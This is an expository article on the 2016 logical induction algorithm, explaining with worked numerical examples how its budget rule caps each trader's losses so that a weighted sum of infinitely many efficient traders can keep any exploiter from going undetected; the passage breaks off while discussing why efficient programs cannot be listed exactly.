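# How a logical inductor combines infinitely many traders using budgets and weights

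## Markets in logical sentences and what it means to exploit them

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities as proofs come in. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) introduced the method, and its central idea is to treat a probability as a price. If a statement has probability 30%, anyone may buy or sell, for 0.30, a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The probabilities count as reasonable if no trading program from a very large class can make unlimited money by trading at these prices.

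That class is infinite, since it contains every trading program that runs fast enough, so a single list of prices must keep infinitely many programs from exploiting it. The 2016 algorithm adds all of them into a single trader, and it caps what each program may lose and weights what each contributes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

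### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. The definition of pi already fixes the digit, so thinking, or a few lines of code, would settle φ. Someone who hasn't done the calculation is still uncertain, and 10% looks like a sensible probability, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour one. This uncertainty is logical, whereas uncertainty about a coin toss in another room is empirical, because no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed.

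Standard probability theory doesn't allow that 10%, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, and since every statement implies a theorem, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain of φ. If the digit is something else, the same reasoning forces the probability down to 0. So a reasoner who follows the rules perfectly must already know the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Several people have proposed versions of a fix that applies the rule only after somebody has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what the probability should be before there is a proof.

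The usual defence of the rules of probability is a betting argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. In this argument, a person's probabilities are the prices at which she will take either side of a bet. If those prices break the rules, a bookie can assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the person loses whatever happens. But a bookie who has computed the digit can also take money from anyone who offers bets on φ at 10%, so immunity to every possible bookie requires knowing all of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the test by counting only bookies that are programs with limited computing time and that win without limit while risking only a limited amount.

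### Shares, proofs and plausible worlds

A market is a computable sequence of price lists for shares of logical sentences, one list for each day. A share pays 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is not. The price of a sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is a rational number between 0 and 1, and is also the market's probability for φ that day. In the 2016 algorithm, every list is finite, and any sentence not on a day's list has price 0 that day.

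A deductive process announces which sentences have been proved, much as someone announces the result of an election so that shares in an election market can pay out. It is a computable procedure that reveals a finite set D_n of proved sentences by day n, with each set containing the one before. In a standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. A theorem whose shortest proof fills twenty pages then appears only after tens of thousands of days, and the aim is to have good prices long before that. Some sentences are never proved or disproved, because the axioms leave them undecided.

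The definition therefore cannot wait for payouts, so Garrabrant and colleagues value shares across all the ways the truth might still turn out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the propositional connectives, so that "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true, "not A" is true exactly when A is false, and so on. This condition is weak enough that, until the calculation of the digit appears, φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others, although arithmetic permits only one of the two. They use a weak condition because a program can check it for any finite set of sentences, whereas no program can check consistency with the whole of arithmetic. As D_n grows, some worlds stop being plausible.

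### Orders written as functions of the price

Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 0.40 and sells 2 shares of ψ at 0.30. The order costs 3 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.60, so the transaction, cash included, is −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. Traders may sell shares they do not own, but they then owe 1 per share if the sentence is true. Any trade is worth exactly zero at the day's own prices, so a trader gains only if those prices turn out to have been wrong.

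Traders in this market do not submit numbers of shares, however. They submit a formula for each number, with the prices as variables. A trading strategy for day n has the form

T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − P_n(φ₁)) + … + ξ_k·(φ_k − P_n(φ_k)),

where φ₁ − P_n(φ₁) stands for one share of φ₁ bought at the day's price, and ξ₁ is a function that turns the prices up to and including day n into a quantity, negative for a sale.

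Traders submit formulas rather than fixed orders because the algorithm computes the day's prices after it receives their strategies. Given a fixed order to buy one share of φ, the algorithm could set the price at 1, the most the share can ever return. A useful strategy therefore has to be able to express "buy only if the price is low". If the prices came first and traders could then respond however they liked, the algorithm would have to predict their responses. With a formula, the trader's order adapts to the price, and the algorithm can work out the order at any price it is considering.

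The functions must also be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order as little as one likes. Garrabrant and colleagues allow any formula built from present and past prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. "Buy one share if the price is below 0.80" breaks the rule, because the order jumps from one share to none at 0.80. A permitted version buys one share at any price up to 0.70, none from 0.80 upwards, and (0.80 − p)/0.10 of a share at a price p in between, or 0.6 of a share at 0.74.

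Without continuity, a trader could exploit the market using sentences about the market's own prices. Arithmetic can express claims about the outputs of programs, and the market is a program, so there is a sentence χ that is true exactly when today's price of χ is below 0.50. A trader could buy one share of χ if the price is below 0.50 and sell one otherwise. At 0.49, χ is true and the trader gains 0.51 by buying, while at 0.50, χ is false and the trader gains 0.50 by selling. With a new sentence of this kind every day, the trader gains at least 0.50 a day, whatever prices the market sets. A continuous strategy that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must do neither at some price in between, where it gains nothing. Requiring continuity in effect lets traders see prices only with finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for the day's χ converges to 0.50,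 eventually coming so close that no permitted strategy can distinguish whether it is above or below 0.50.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one per day. It is efficient if some program, given only the day number n, can write the day-n strategy in time polynomial in n, say within 5n³ + 100 steps. Prices enter only as variables in the formula the program writes. Because the time limit applies only to writing the strategy, an efficient trader can trade sentences that are too hard for it to check. For example, "The digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7" is short to write, but every known way of computing that digit takes a number of steps exponential in n.

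In their shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe the choice of polynomial time as not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as a multiple of n² steps, would give a logical inductor that runs faster but misses more patterns.

### What a trader's holdings are worth

Let A be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" and B the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd". In formal arithmetic, both begin with "there is a number k such that". Propositional logic treats two such sentences as unrelated, so all four combinations of truth values are plausible at the start. A trader buys one share of A at 0.40 on day 1 and one share of B at 0.30 on day 2. On day 3, the trader does nothing, and the deductive process outputs "A or B".

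| Day | Holdings | Neither true | Only A true | Only B true | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 + A | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.70 + A + B | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 3 | −0.70 + A + B | no longer plausible | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

On day 2 the trader may be down 0.70 or up 1.30. On day 3 the worlds in which both shares are worthless are ruled out, and the trader is ahead by at least 0.30 in every remaining world because the two prices added up to less than 1. Neither A nor B has been proved at this point, and the trader's program contains no information about whether the digit is even.

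Now collect every value of this kind, for every day n and every world plausible on that day. In symbols, the collection is

{ W(T₁ + … + T_n) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n },

where W(T₁ + … + T_n) is the worth, in world W, of everything the trader has bought and sold so far. The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound and no upper bound. Suppose the prices of A and B stay at 0.40 and 0.30, and the trader buys another pair every day from day 3 onwards. Each pair adds at least 0.30 in every plausible world, while the holdings have never been worth less than −0.70, so the trader exploits the market. Buying one share a day of "1 + 1 = 2" at a constant price of 0.50 does the same. If the proof appears on day 10, the worst plausible value is −4.50, on day 9, and from day 10 the holdings are worth 0.50n in every plausible world.

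The lower bound separates exploitation from gambling. Suppose a trader pays 0.50 every day for a share of a sentence that can be neither proved nor disproved. After n days, its holdings are worth 0.50n in some plausible worlds and −0.50n in others. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it does not exploit the market. A trader that makes a million and then stops does not exploit the market either, because its gains are bounded above. The definition therefore puts no constraint on the prices of any particular day, and a logical inductor would still be one if its first thousand price lists were replaced with nonsense.

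A trader can meet the condition on the upper side without ever being paid. Suppose the market prices an undecided sentence φ at 1/2 on day 1 and halves the price each day, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader spends less than 1 in total, so its holdings, net of what it spent, are never worth less than −1. In the plausible worlds where φ is true, they are worth more than n − 1 on day n. The trader therefore exploits the market, even though φ will never be proved and its shares will never pay out. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the condition on a logical inductor as the absence of any polynomial-time trader that makes unbounded profit with bounded risk, which is accurate as long as "profit" means worth in some plausible world. This definition makes a market exploitable if it lets the price of a sentence fall toward 0 when the axioms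 do not refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that in a logical inductor, the price of such a sentence tends to a limit above 0.

### The criterion and the algorithm that meets it

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the criterion.

The criterion gives no rule for computing any particular probability. The argument for it is that a regularity an efficient program can find is also an opportunity to trade. Let the sentence for day n be the earlier one about position 10^n of pi. If the prices of these sentences stayed near 0.05, a trader that bought a little of each would be paying 0.05 for shares that turn out to be worth 1 about one time in ten. If its stakes were small enough to survive losing streaks, its gains would grow without limit. If prices stayed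 near 0.15, a trader that sold shares could gain in the same way. The day-n price therefore has to approach 0.10, provided that the digits look random to every permitted strategy. The price of any one sentence stays near 0.10 only until the deductive process settles it, and then moves towards 0 or 1, as it does for the sentence about the 87,653rd digit.

It isn't obvious that any computable market could pass such a test. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm, LIA, that computes its prices. LIA has three parts:

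- The budget rule, which they call Budgeter, takes in one trader's strategies so far, the past prices and an allowed loss b, and gives out that trader's strategy for the day, cut back where necessary so that its holdings are never worth less than −b in any plausible world.
- The combined trader, TradingFirm in their terminology, takes in the past prices and gives out one strategy for the day, a weighted sum of the budgeted strategies.
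- The price setter, MarketMaker, takes in that one strategy and the past prices and gives out prices for the day at which the strategy gains at most 2^(-n) in any world.

Each day LIA runs the combined trader, passes the resulting strategy to the price setter and adds the new prices to the record. Over all days, the combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it does not exploit the market. The rest of the proof must show that if any single efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too.

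## Why a weighted sum of traders fails without loss limits

The price setter guards only against the combined trader. This protects the market from every efficient trader only if the combined trader exploits the market whenever one of its members does.

The simplest way to combine the traders is to multiply each trader's daily order by a fixed positive weight, such as 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, and add the results. This can fail even with two traders.

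### Two orders that cancel

Suppose there is a new sentence φ_n every day, and the deductive process outputs it the day after, on day n + 1. Trader A has weight 1/2 and buys one share of φ_n on day n, whatever the price. Trader B has weight 1/4 and sells two. The weighted order for φ_n is then

1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 0 shares.

An order for zero shares gains nothing in any world, so every price between 0 and 1 meets the price setter's condition. Suppose the price is 0.40 every day. Each day, A pays 0.40 for a share that is worth 1 a day later, so it gains 0.60 a day forever. B sells two shares for 0.80 and soon owes 2 on them, so it loses 1.20 a day.

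| Worth after 100 days | If φ_100 is false | If φ_100 is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 60 |
| B | −118 | −120 |
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 |

The proof of φ_100 arrives only on day 101, so both columns are still plausible on day 100. A's holdings are never worth less than −0.40, which is their value on day 1 if φ_1 is false, and their value has no upper limit. A therefore exploits the market, while the sum stays at 0.

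The market's price for φ_n would in fact be 0, lower than the 0.40 assumed here. The price setter of Garrabrant and colleagues gives price 0 to every sentence that its input order doesn't trade, and φ_n drops out of the weighted order. So each day the market would give probability 0 to a sentence that is proved the next day. A would get its shares free and gain 1 a day.

B is a terrible trader, but the sum must include every efficient trader, and B is as efficient as A because its program can run A's program and multiply each quantity by −2. In an ordinary market, B would soon run out of money, and A's buying would then push the price up. Here traders can't run out of money, so B can keep selling for as long as its program produces orders.

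### Smaller weights and daily limits

Giving B a smaller weight does not solve the problem, because a trader with larger orders can still cancel A's. If B's weight is 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, the weighted order becomes a purchase of 0.498 shares, and the price setter has to set the price high enough that this purchase gains at most 2^(-n). By day 10 the price must be at least 0.998, which leaves A almost no profit. But another efficient trader sells 500 shares a day, and at a weight of 1/1,000 its order cancels A's exactly.

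No weight is small enough for trader C, which sells n shares of φ_n on day n. Suppose the sum contains only A and C, and C has weight 1/1,000. The weighted order is a purchase through day 499, zero on day 500, and a sale that grows daily from day 501. The price setter then has to limit what the sum can gain by selling. If the sum sells q shares at price p and the sentence is false, it gains q × p, so p can be at most 2^(-n)/q. From day 501 on, that is practically 0, and A gains almost 1 a day by buying at this price.

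Meanwhile the sum loses more each day, which the price setter permits because its condition limits only the sum's gains. A weight of one in a billion would only postpone the change to day 500 million. If a trader's losses have no limit, multiplying them by a fixed positive weight w doesn't limit them either. For example, the trader eventually loses 1,000/w, which costs the sum 1,000.

Capping the size of each day's order would limit C's trades, but not the total a trader can lose over time. If no trader may buy or sell more than one share a day, B and C each sell one share a day and lose 0.60 a day at a price of 0.40, or 600 after a thousand days. With a cap of 0.01 shares, the same loss takes a hundred times as long. The earlier failure also returns whenever a seller comes before A in the list. If B has weight 1/2 and A has weight 1/4, the weighted order is to sell a quarter of a share every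 day. The price stays near 0, and A again gains almost 1 a day while the sum loses. Hedge, a method for combining the advice of several experts, needs only a limit on each round's loss because it lowers the weight of an expert that does badly, whereas the weights here never change.

The cap could also shrink over time, for example to one share on day 1, half a share on day 2 and a quarter on day 3. No trader would then trade more than two shares in total or lose more than 2. But at 0.40, A would gain at most 1.20, so it would no longer exploit the market. No other schedule does better with these two traders, because A's gains are finite if the daily caps add up to a finite number, and B's losses are infinite if they don't. Any limit that depends only on the date applies equally to A, which is always ahead, and B, which is always behind.

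### Stakes that grow faster than winnings

Some traders make money forever without exploiting the market, and the sum need not match their profits. Suppose a trader buys the same sentences as A, also at 0.40, but buys 10^n shares on day n. This trader is efficient, since writing 10^n takes only n + 1 digits.

| Day | Shares bought | Cost | Total worth if the new sentence is false | Total worth if it is true |
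|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | −34 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 400 | −334 | 666 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4,000 | −3,334 | 6,666 |

Each sentence turns out to be true, so the trader wins every round and its profits grow tenfold each time. But on the day of each purchase, the deductive process has not yet output the new sentence, and a world in which it is false is still plausible. The values −4, −34, −334 and so on therefore all count, even though the losses never happen. These values have no lower bound.

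A definition of exploitation that looked only at results would count a trader using an old gambling system as exploiting the market. Suppose a sequence of sentences is true half the time, with no pattern that an efficient program can find, and each result shows in the next day's prices. The right price for each new sentence is 0.50. The trader buys one share, doubles its purchase after each false sentence, and goes back to one share after a true one. If the first two sentences are false and the third is true, it loses 0.50 and 1.00 and then gains 2.00, so it ends the round 0.50 ahead. Every round ends with the same gain, however long it lasts, and the market can't prevent this by changing its prices, because they are already right.

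The doubling trader risks large losses along the way. After nine false sentences in a row, it has lost 255.50 in the round and spends 256 on the next purchase. In a patternless sequence, longer and longer runs of false sentences keep occurring, so the trader's possible losses grow past any limit and it does not exploit the market. If no run of false sentences were ever longer than nine, its losses would have a limit and it would exploit the market. This is the right result, because the sentence after nine false ones would then be certain to be true, and 0.50 would be the wrong price for it.

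A trader can exploit the market even if its stakes keep growing. Suppose it starts with 4 of its own money and always puts everything it has into the next sentence. At 0.40 a share, it buys 10 shares on day 1. If it keeps winning, these are worth 10 the next day and pay for 25 shares, which pay for 62.5 shares on day 3. Its holdings are never worth less than −4 in any plausible world, because it only stakes its first 4 and its winnings. In the worlds where it keeps winning, the value of its holdings has no upper limit. The tenfold trader fails to exploit the market because its stakes grow faster than its winnings, which can multiply its money by at most 2.5 a day at this price.

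Even without the tenfold trader, a logical inductor cannot keep pricing these sentences at 0.40, because trader A, which buys them one share at a time, exploits a market that does.

### What a loss limit has to do

Suppose that trader E exploits the market and has weight w in the sum, and that everyone else in the sum, after weighting, never loses more than L between them in any plausible world. Then, in every plausible world,

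worth of the sum ≥ w × (worth of E) − L.

E's worth has a lower bound and no upper bound, so the same is true of the right-hand side of the inequality. It is therefore also true of the sum, so the sum exploits the market. This argument fails in the two-trader example because B's losses have no limit, so no finite L exists and the inequality cannot be used.

L is finite only if every trader's loss is limited, because a single trader like C can make the sum's possible loss unlimited. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their budget rule as a way to convert a trader with "potentially infinite losses" into one that can lose only a fixed amount. But limiting each trader separately is not enough, because there are infinitely many traders. If the trader at place k in the list could lose up to 2^k and had weight 2^(-k), each would contribute a possible loss of 1, and together they could lose any amount.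 If the trader at place k could lose only k, the weighted total would be 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 2. The weights in the 2016 construction also keep the total possible loss to at most 2.

The limit must also let exploiters keep trading. Setting every order to zero would bound all losses but stop the exploiters too, and the shrinking daily cap was not much better. A fixed total limit can do similar damage. The earlier trader in "1 + 1 = 2" is down 4.50 at worst before the proof arrives. With a limit of 1, it reaches the limit after two purchases, before the proof arrives. A limit of 5 would not have restricted it, but another exploiter may need 500, and there is no way to determine this beforehand. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore enter each trader many times, with limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on. An exploiter trades freely in every copy whose limit is larger than its worst loss.

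A more familiar arrangement would give each trader a bank balance. *Market Logic I*, an essay that sketches a variation on the 2016 market but not a full algorithm, does this. A new trader arrives each day with a finite sum of money, and all the money in the economy totals at most 1 dollar. No trader may spend more than it has, and a trader that sells shares it does not own must hold 1 dollar for each share it owes. B would not last long under this rule. To sell 0.2 shares at 0.40, it must hold 0.20 dollars. The sale brings in 0.08, so B has to supply the other 0.12. The next day φ_1 is proved, and B owes the full 0.20. If 0.12 was all the money it had, it can no longer trade.

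Cash in hand is a crude measure of risk, though, because it treats each sale separately. Suppose a trader sells one share of a sentence and one share of its negation for a total of $1.05. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the trader will owe exactly $1 and keep $0.05. The cash rule still requires the trader to have $2 in hand, including $0.95 of its own, and a trader without that much must sell less or nothing. The budget rule instead values all of a trader's holdings together in each plausible world, so it counts this trade as having no risk of loss.

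## How the budget rule caps a trader's losses

To hold a trader to its allowed loss b, the budget rule works from a running account of what the trader's original orders are worth in each plausible world. On day n there are two cases:

- If the original orders would have lost b or more by the end of some earlier day, in some world that was plausible on that day, the new order is zero.
- Otherwise the new order is today's original order, multiplied by a factor that is greater than 0 and at most 1.

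Write T₁, T₂, … for the original strategies. The factor is the smallest value, over all worlds W plausible today, of

1 / max(1, −W(T_n) / (b + W(T₁ + … + T_{n−1}))).

The numerator of the inner fraction, −W(T_n), is what today's order loses in world W, and it is negative if the order gains. The denominator is the money the trader has left in W, which is b plus the worth of all its earlier orders. The factor is 1 / max(1, today's loss / money left), in the plausible world that makes it smallest. If the loss is no bigger than the money left in every plausible world, the factor is 1 and the whole order goes through. If the loss in some plausible world is three times the money left, the factor is at most 1/3.

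### Trader B with a budget of 10

Trader B from the last section sells two shares of each day's new sentence φ_n, which the deductive process outputs a day later. At a constant price of 0.40, it loses 1.20 a day. Its budget is b = 10.

| Day | Worth of earlier orders | Money left | Loss on the full order if φ_n is true | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 8.80 | 1.20 | 2 |
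| 8 | −8.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2 |
| 9 | −9.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2/3 |
| 10 | −10.80 (original orders) | – | – | 0 |

After eight days B has lost 9.60, which leaves 0.40 of its budget. Its ninth order could lose 1.20, so the rule scales the order by 1/3. B sells two thirds of a share, loses 0.40, and is down exactly 10. Without scaling, B's orders would have lost 10.80 by then, which is more than b, so the rule bars B from trading from day ten on. The bar is permanent because the rule checks the unscaled losses on every earlier day, and day nine is an earlier day from then on.

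The rule would fail without the zero case, which applies to B on day ten, when its original orders leave it with 10 − 10.80 = −0.80. Without the zero case, the fraction would be 1.20 / (−0.80) = −1.5, the maximum of 1 and −1.5 would be 1, and B could go back to selling two full shares a day. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reading notes on the 2016 proof, Rice wonders whether the zero case ever applies, and takes it to be there so that the rule has an answer in every situation.

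The budget rule fixes the earlier example in which the sum of two traders failed. In that example, A buys one share a day with weight 1/2 and B sells two with weight 1/4. If each has a budget of 10, their weighted orders still cancel for the first five days, so the price is 0. B receives nothing for its shares and loses 2 a day, which uses up its budget by the end of day five. From day six the weighted order is A's purchase of half a share, and the price setter must limit the gain on it to 2^(-n) on day n. The price on day six is therefore at least 0.96875. A gains 5 in the first five days and at most 0.0625 in total after that, so it no longer exploits the market.

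### Why the worst plausible world sets the factor

The rule has to work before anyone knows which plausible world is right. In Rice's example, a woman with $10 is about to lose $30 according to Alice, or $50 according to Bob. One of them is right, but she doesn't know which. If she scales her spending by 10/50, she loses $10 if Bob is right and $6 if Alice is. Scaling by 10/30 would cost her $16.67 if Bob were right.

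In that example she has $10 whoever is right. A trader's money left usually differs from world to world, and the rule compares each world's loss with the money left in that world. Suppose a trader with b = 10 has bought 10 shares of an unsettled sentence ψ (one that the deductive process has neither proved nor refuted) at 0.50. It has 15 left if ψ is true and 5 left if ψ is false. Today it wants to buy 20 shares of an unrelated sentence at 0.50, which could lose 10. It can afford that loss in worlds where ψ is true, but in worlds where ψ is false the loss is twice the money left. The rule therefore scales the purchase by a factor of 1/2, and the trader buys 10 shares.

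Suppose the trader wants 20 shares of "not ψ" at 0.50 instead. This order could also lose 10, but only where ψ is true, and there the trader has 15. Where ψ is false, the order gains 10. So the factor is 1, and the trader's worst possible position after the trade is still a loss of 5.

The budget rule multiplies every part of the order, including the cash, by the same factor. This keeps the trade's proportions, so a trader that buys one sentence and sells another to profit from the difference in price keeps its hedge. Trimming only the half that looked risky would leave the other half unhedged. The scaled order is still worth zero at the day's prices, as every trading strategy must be.

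### Why the factor depends on today's prices

The loss from an order depends on today's prices, but the budget rule runs before the price setter has chosen them. The rule therefore outputs a formula for the factor, with today's prices as variables. On day nine, B has 0.40 left. If B sells two shares of φ₉ at price p, it would lose 2(1 − p) if φ₉ is true, so its factor is 1 / max(1, 5(1 − p)).

| Price of φ₉ | Loss on two shares | Factor | Shares sold | Loss on the new order |
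|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2.00 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

A fixed number would have to be safe at every price, so it could be no more than 1/5. It would then cut B's order even at prices of 0.80 and above, where B can afford the full trade. Such cuts would be a serious problem for good traders, because the argument that exploiters survive the rule depends on their orders going through unchanged.

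The new strategy also has to be continuous in the price, or the price setter might not be able to find a price for it. Under a simpler rule, "trade in full if you can afford it and otherwise not at all", B's order on day nine would jump from nothing to two shares at a price of 0.80. The actual factor rises smoothly from 1/5 at price 0 to 1 at price 0.80 and stays there.

The budgeted trade is a formula that the market's rules allow. By day n all the earlier prices are known, so the money left in each world is a fixed positive number, and dividing by it is the same as multiplying by a constant. The remaining operation, 1/max(1, x), is permitted. So is taking the smallest of several factors, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). The ban on trading takes effect abruptly, but it depends only on past prices, which the price setter can no longer change.

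### Why the check is finite

A world gives a truth value to every sentence, so there are infinitely many worlds. But the worth of a trader's holdings depends only on the sentences it has traded, which are finite in number by day n. The program can list every way of assigning true and false to them. For each assignment, it checks whether some choice of truth values for the basic sentences (those that propositional logic can't break into smaller ones) agrees with the assignment and makes everything in D_n true. This check ends because D_n is finite and computable.

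By day nine B has traded nine sentences, which gives 2⁹ = 512 assignments. The deductive process has output φ₁ to φ₈, so only two assignments remain plausible, one with φ₉ true and one with φ₉ false. The rule computes a factor for each and uses the smaller. It also requires checking each earlier day, using the worlds that were plausible on that day, to see whether B is barred from trading.

The number of assignments doubles with every new sentence, so the budgeted version of an efficient trader is usually not efficient. It doesn't need to be efficient, because the price setter can handle any computable strategy, however long the trader takes to produce it.

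### Three properties of the rule

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three facts about the budget rule, and these are the only facts about the rule that the rest of the construction uses. All three concern a trader's worth at the market's actual prices.

The budget rule leaves the trader's order for day n unchanged if, on every day up to and including day n, the trader's original orders so far are together worth more than −b in every world plausible on that day.

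To prove this, note first that the bar does not apply, since the original orders have never lost b or more. In every world W plausible on day n, the supposition also gives

b + W(T₁ + … + T_{n−1}) + W(T_n) > 0.

Moving the last term to the other side shows that the money left is greater than today's loss. The fraction is therefore less than 1 in every plausible world, so every maximum is 1 and the factor is also 1.

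The worth must be strictly more than −b. The trader from the last section, which starts with 4 of its own and stakes everything each day, has lost 4 in its worst plausible world. With b = 4, its first order goes through in full, but the rule blocks all its orders from day two on. With b = 5, the rule never reduces its orders, even as its stakes grow without limit, because the money left includes its winnings.

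On every day, the budgeted orders placed so far are together worth at least −b in every world plausible on that day, so the trader loses at most b.

Suppose first that the rule has not barred the trader by day n. Then the total value of the original orders stayed above −b on all earlier days, so by the first property the budgeted orders on those days were the same as the originals. The rule therefore correctly computes how much money the trader has left. In a world where today's full order would lose more than that, the factor is at most the money left divided by the loss, so the reduced order loses at most the money left. Otherwise, the full order would lose no more than the money left, and a factor of at most 1 can't increase the loss. In both cases the trader's total is at least −b.

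Now suppose the rule has barred the trader. Its holdings have not changed since the last day it could trade, when they were worth at least −b in every plausible world, by the previous argument. Every world plausible now was also plausible then, because the set D_n only grows, so the bound still holds.

**Exploiters survive.** If a trader exploits the market, its budgeted version also exploits it for some b.

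A trader that exploits the market has a worth with a lower bound but no upper bound, so there is a whole number b for which its worth always stays above −b. With a budget of b or more, the rule never changes the trader's orders, so the budgeted version has the same holdings as the original and also exploits the market. If the budget is too small, the rule eventually bars the trader from trading. Its holdings are then fixed and have finite value, so it cannot exploit the market.

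The rule reduces a trader's order on at most one day. If, in some plausible world, today's order loses more than the trader has left, then its original orders have lost more than b in that world, and the rule bars it from tomorrow on. This can happen to a trader that is winning. Suppose a trader with b = 10 buys 10^n shares on day n at 0.40 each. It makes 6 on its first purchase, so it has 16 left on day two. Its next order costs 40, so the rule scales it by 0.4, to 40 shares costing 16. When the sentence turns out to be true, the trader is 30 ahead, but it can never trade again because its original order could have left it 34 down. With any larger budget, the rule still eventually bars this trader, because its possible losses grow without limit.

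### Money locked up in unsettled shares

The rule counts a loss as possible until the deductive process rules it out, and this can hold back traders that never make a bad purchase. Suppose a trader buys one share of a new theorem each day at 0.90, and after 100 days none of the proofs has appeared. All 100 sentences are false in some plausible world, so the trader has a plausible loss of 90. Its budget b must be a whole number greater than 90, so at least 91. The trader will end up 10 ahead once the proofs arrive, but until then the full 90 counts against its budget.

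With b = 50, this trader buys 55 shares for 49.50, spends its last 0.50 on five ninths of a share, and can't trade after that. It eventually makes a profit of 5.56 from the proofs, but has no way to use the money. The paper's sum also includes copies of the trader with larger budgets, but at smaller weights.

No budget is enough if the delays grow fast enough. Suppose the trader buys one share a day at 0.90, and the theorem it buys on day n is proved on day 2n. On day 100, half of its shares have paid off, for a gain of 5, and the other half could still lose 45, so its worst plausible total is −40. On day 1,000 it is −400. The trader eventually makes 0.10 on every share, but it does not exploit the market because its worst plausible total falls without limit.

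The trader can avoid this by limiting what it has at stake. Suppose it buys a share at 0.90 and waits for the proof before buying another. If it notices each proof as soon as it appears, it buys on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It has made 1.00 by day 1,024, and its profit eventually passes any amount. Its holdings are never worth less than −0.90, so it exploits the market, and b = 1 is enough. A trader that buys every day makes far more if one ignores the risk, but that risk has no limit.

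Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that a logical inductor learns to give theorems high prices before their proofs appear, provided that an efficient program can list the theorems. Their trader buys fractions of shares and never holds more than one share in total that it counts as unsettled. An efficient trader may not have time to run the deductive process up to the current day, so on day n it spends only n steps checking whether each sentence is settled. It counts the sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds, so it may free money later than necessary but never too early.

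If the price is too low on infinitely many days, a trader that waits still buys an unlimited number of shares over time. Suppose instead that its purchases came to a finite total. From some day on, all later purchases would total less than half a share. Once the earlier purchases had settled, at least half of the trader's allowance would be free, so it would buy at least half a share at the next low price, which is a contradiction.

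Some traders don't need a proof to get their money back. Suppose a trader buys a sentence when its price drops below 0.40 and sells when it rises above 0.60. If it buys 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it makes a profit each time, but its possible losses grow without limit, so the budget rule will block it. If it never holds more than one share, it gains at least 0.20 per swing and can never lose more than 0.40 overall. Selling cancels the share it holds, so its money doesn't stay tied up even if the sentence is undecidable. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous version of this trader to show that the price of each sentence in a logical inductor must converge to a limit, since otherwise the trader would exploit the market.

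*Logical Induction* proves a general result for a trader that runs many separate investments, each of which eventually gains at least a fixed fraction ε of the number of shares it trades. The trader counts an investment as open until its remaining trades total at most ε/3 times the number of shares it trades overall, and its worst plausible worth is at least 2ε/3 times that number. The remaining trades can then lose at most half of the gain already guaranteed, so the trader can safely release the money. It scales down each new investment so that the shares in all the open ones never total more than 1, which keeps its own worth from falling below −1.

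An investment's return can be guaranteed while all its sentences are still undecided. For example, a trader might buy one share of A at 0.40 and one share of B at 0.30 before the deductive process outputs "A or B". The output guarantees the trader a gain of at least 0.30 on two shares, so ε, the guaranteed gain per share, is 0.15. Since the trader has no trades left to make, it can reinvest its money that day, even if neither A nor B is ever proved. In a logical inductor, such opportunities can't keep recurring with a fixed return, because a trader that kept reinvesting its released money in them would exploit the market.

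## Listing every efficient trader and adding them up

The budget rule applies to one trader at a time. To add up all the efficient traders, LIA first needs a program that lists them. It can't use the obvious list, which contains every program that runs in polynomial time and no others, because no program can produce that list.

### Why no program can list exactly the efficient programs

For any program H that takes no input, we can build a trader's program X that starts each day n by running H for n steps. If H has not finished by then, X orders one share of the day's sentence and stops. If H has finished, X loops forever. When H runs forever, X does only a little work each day, so it is efficient. When H finishes after 4,000 steps, X hangs on day 4,000 and every day after that, so it is not efficient.

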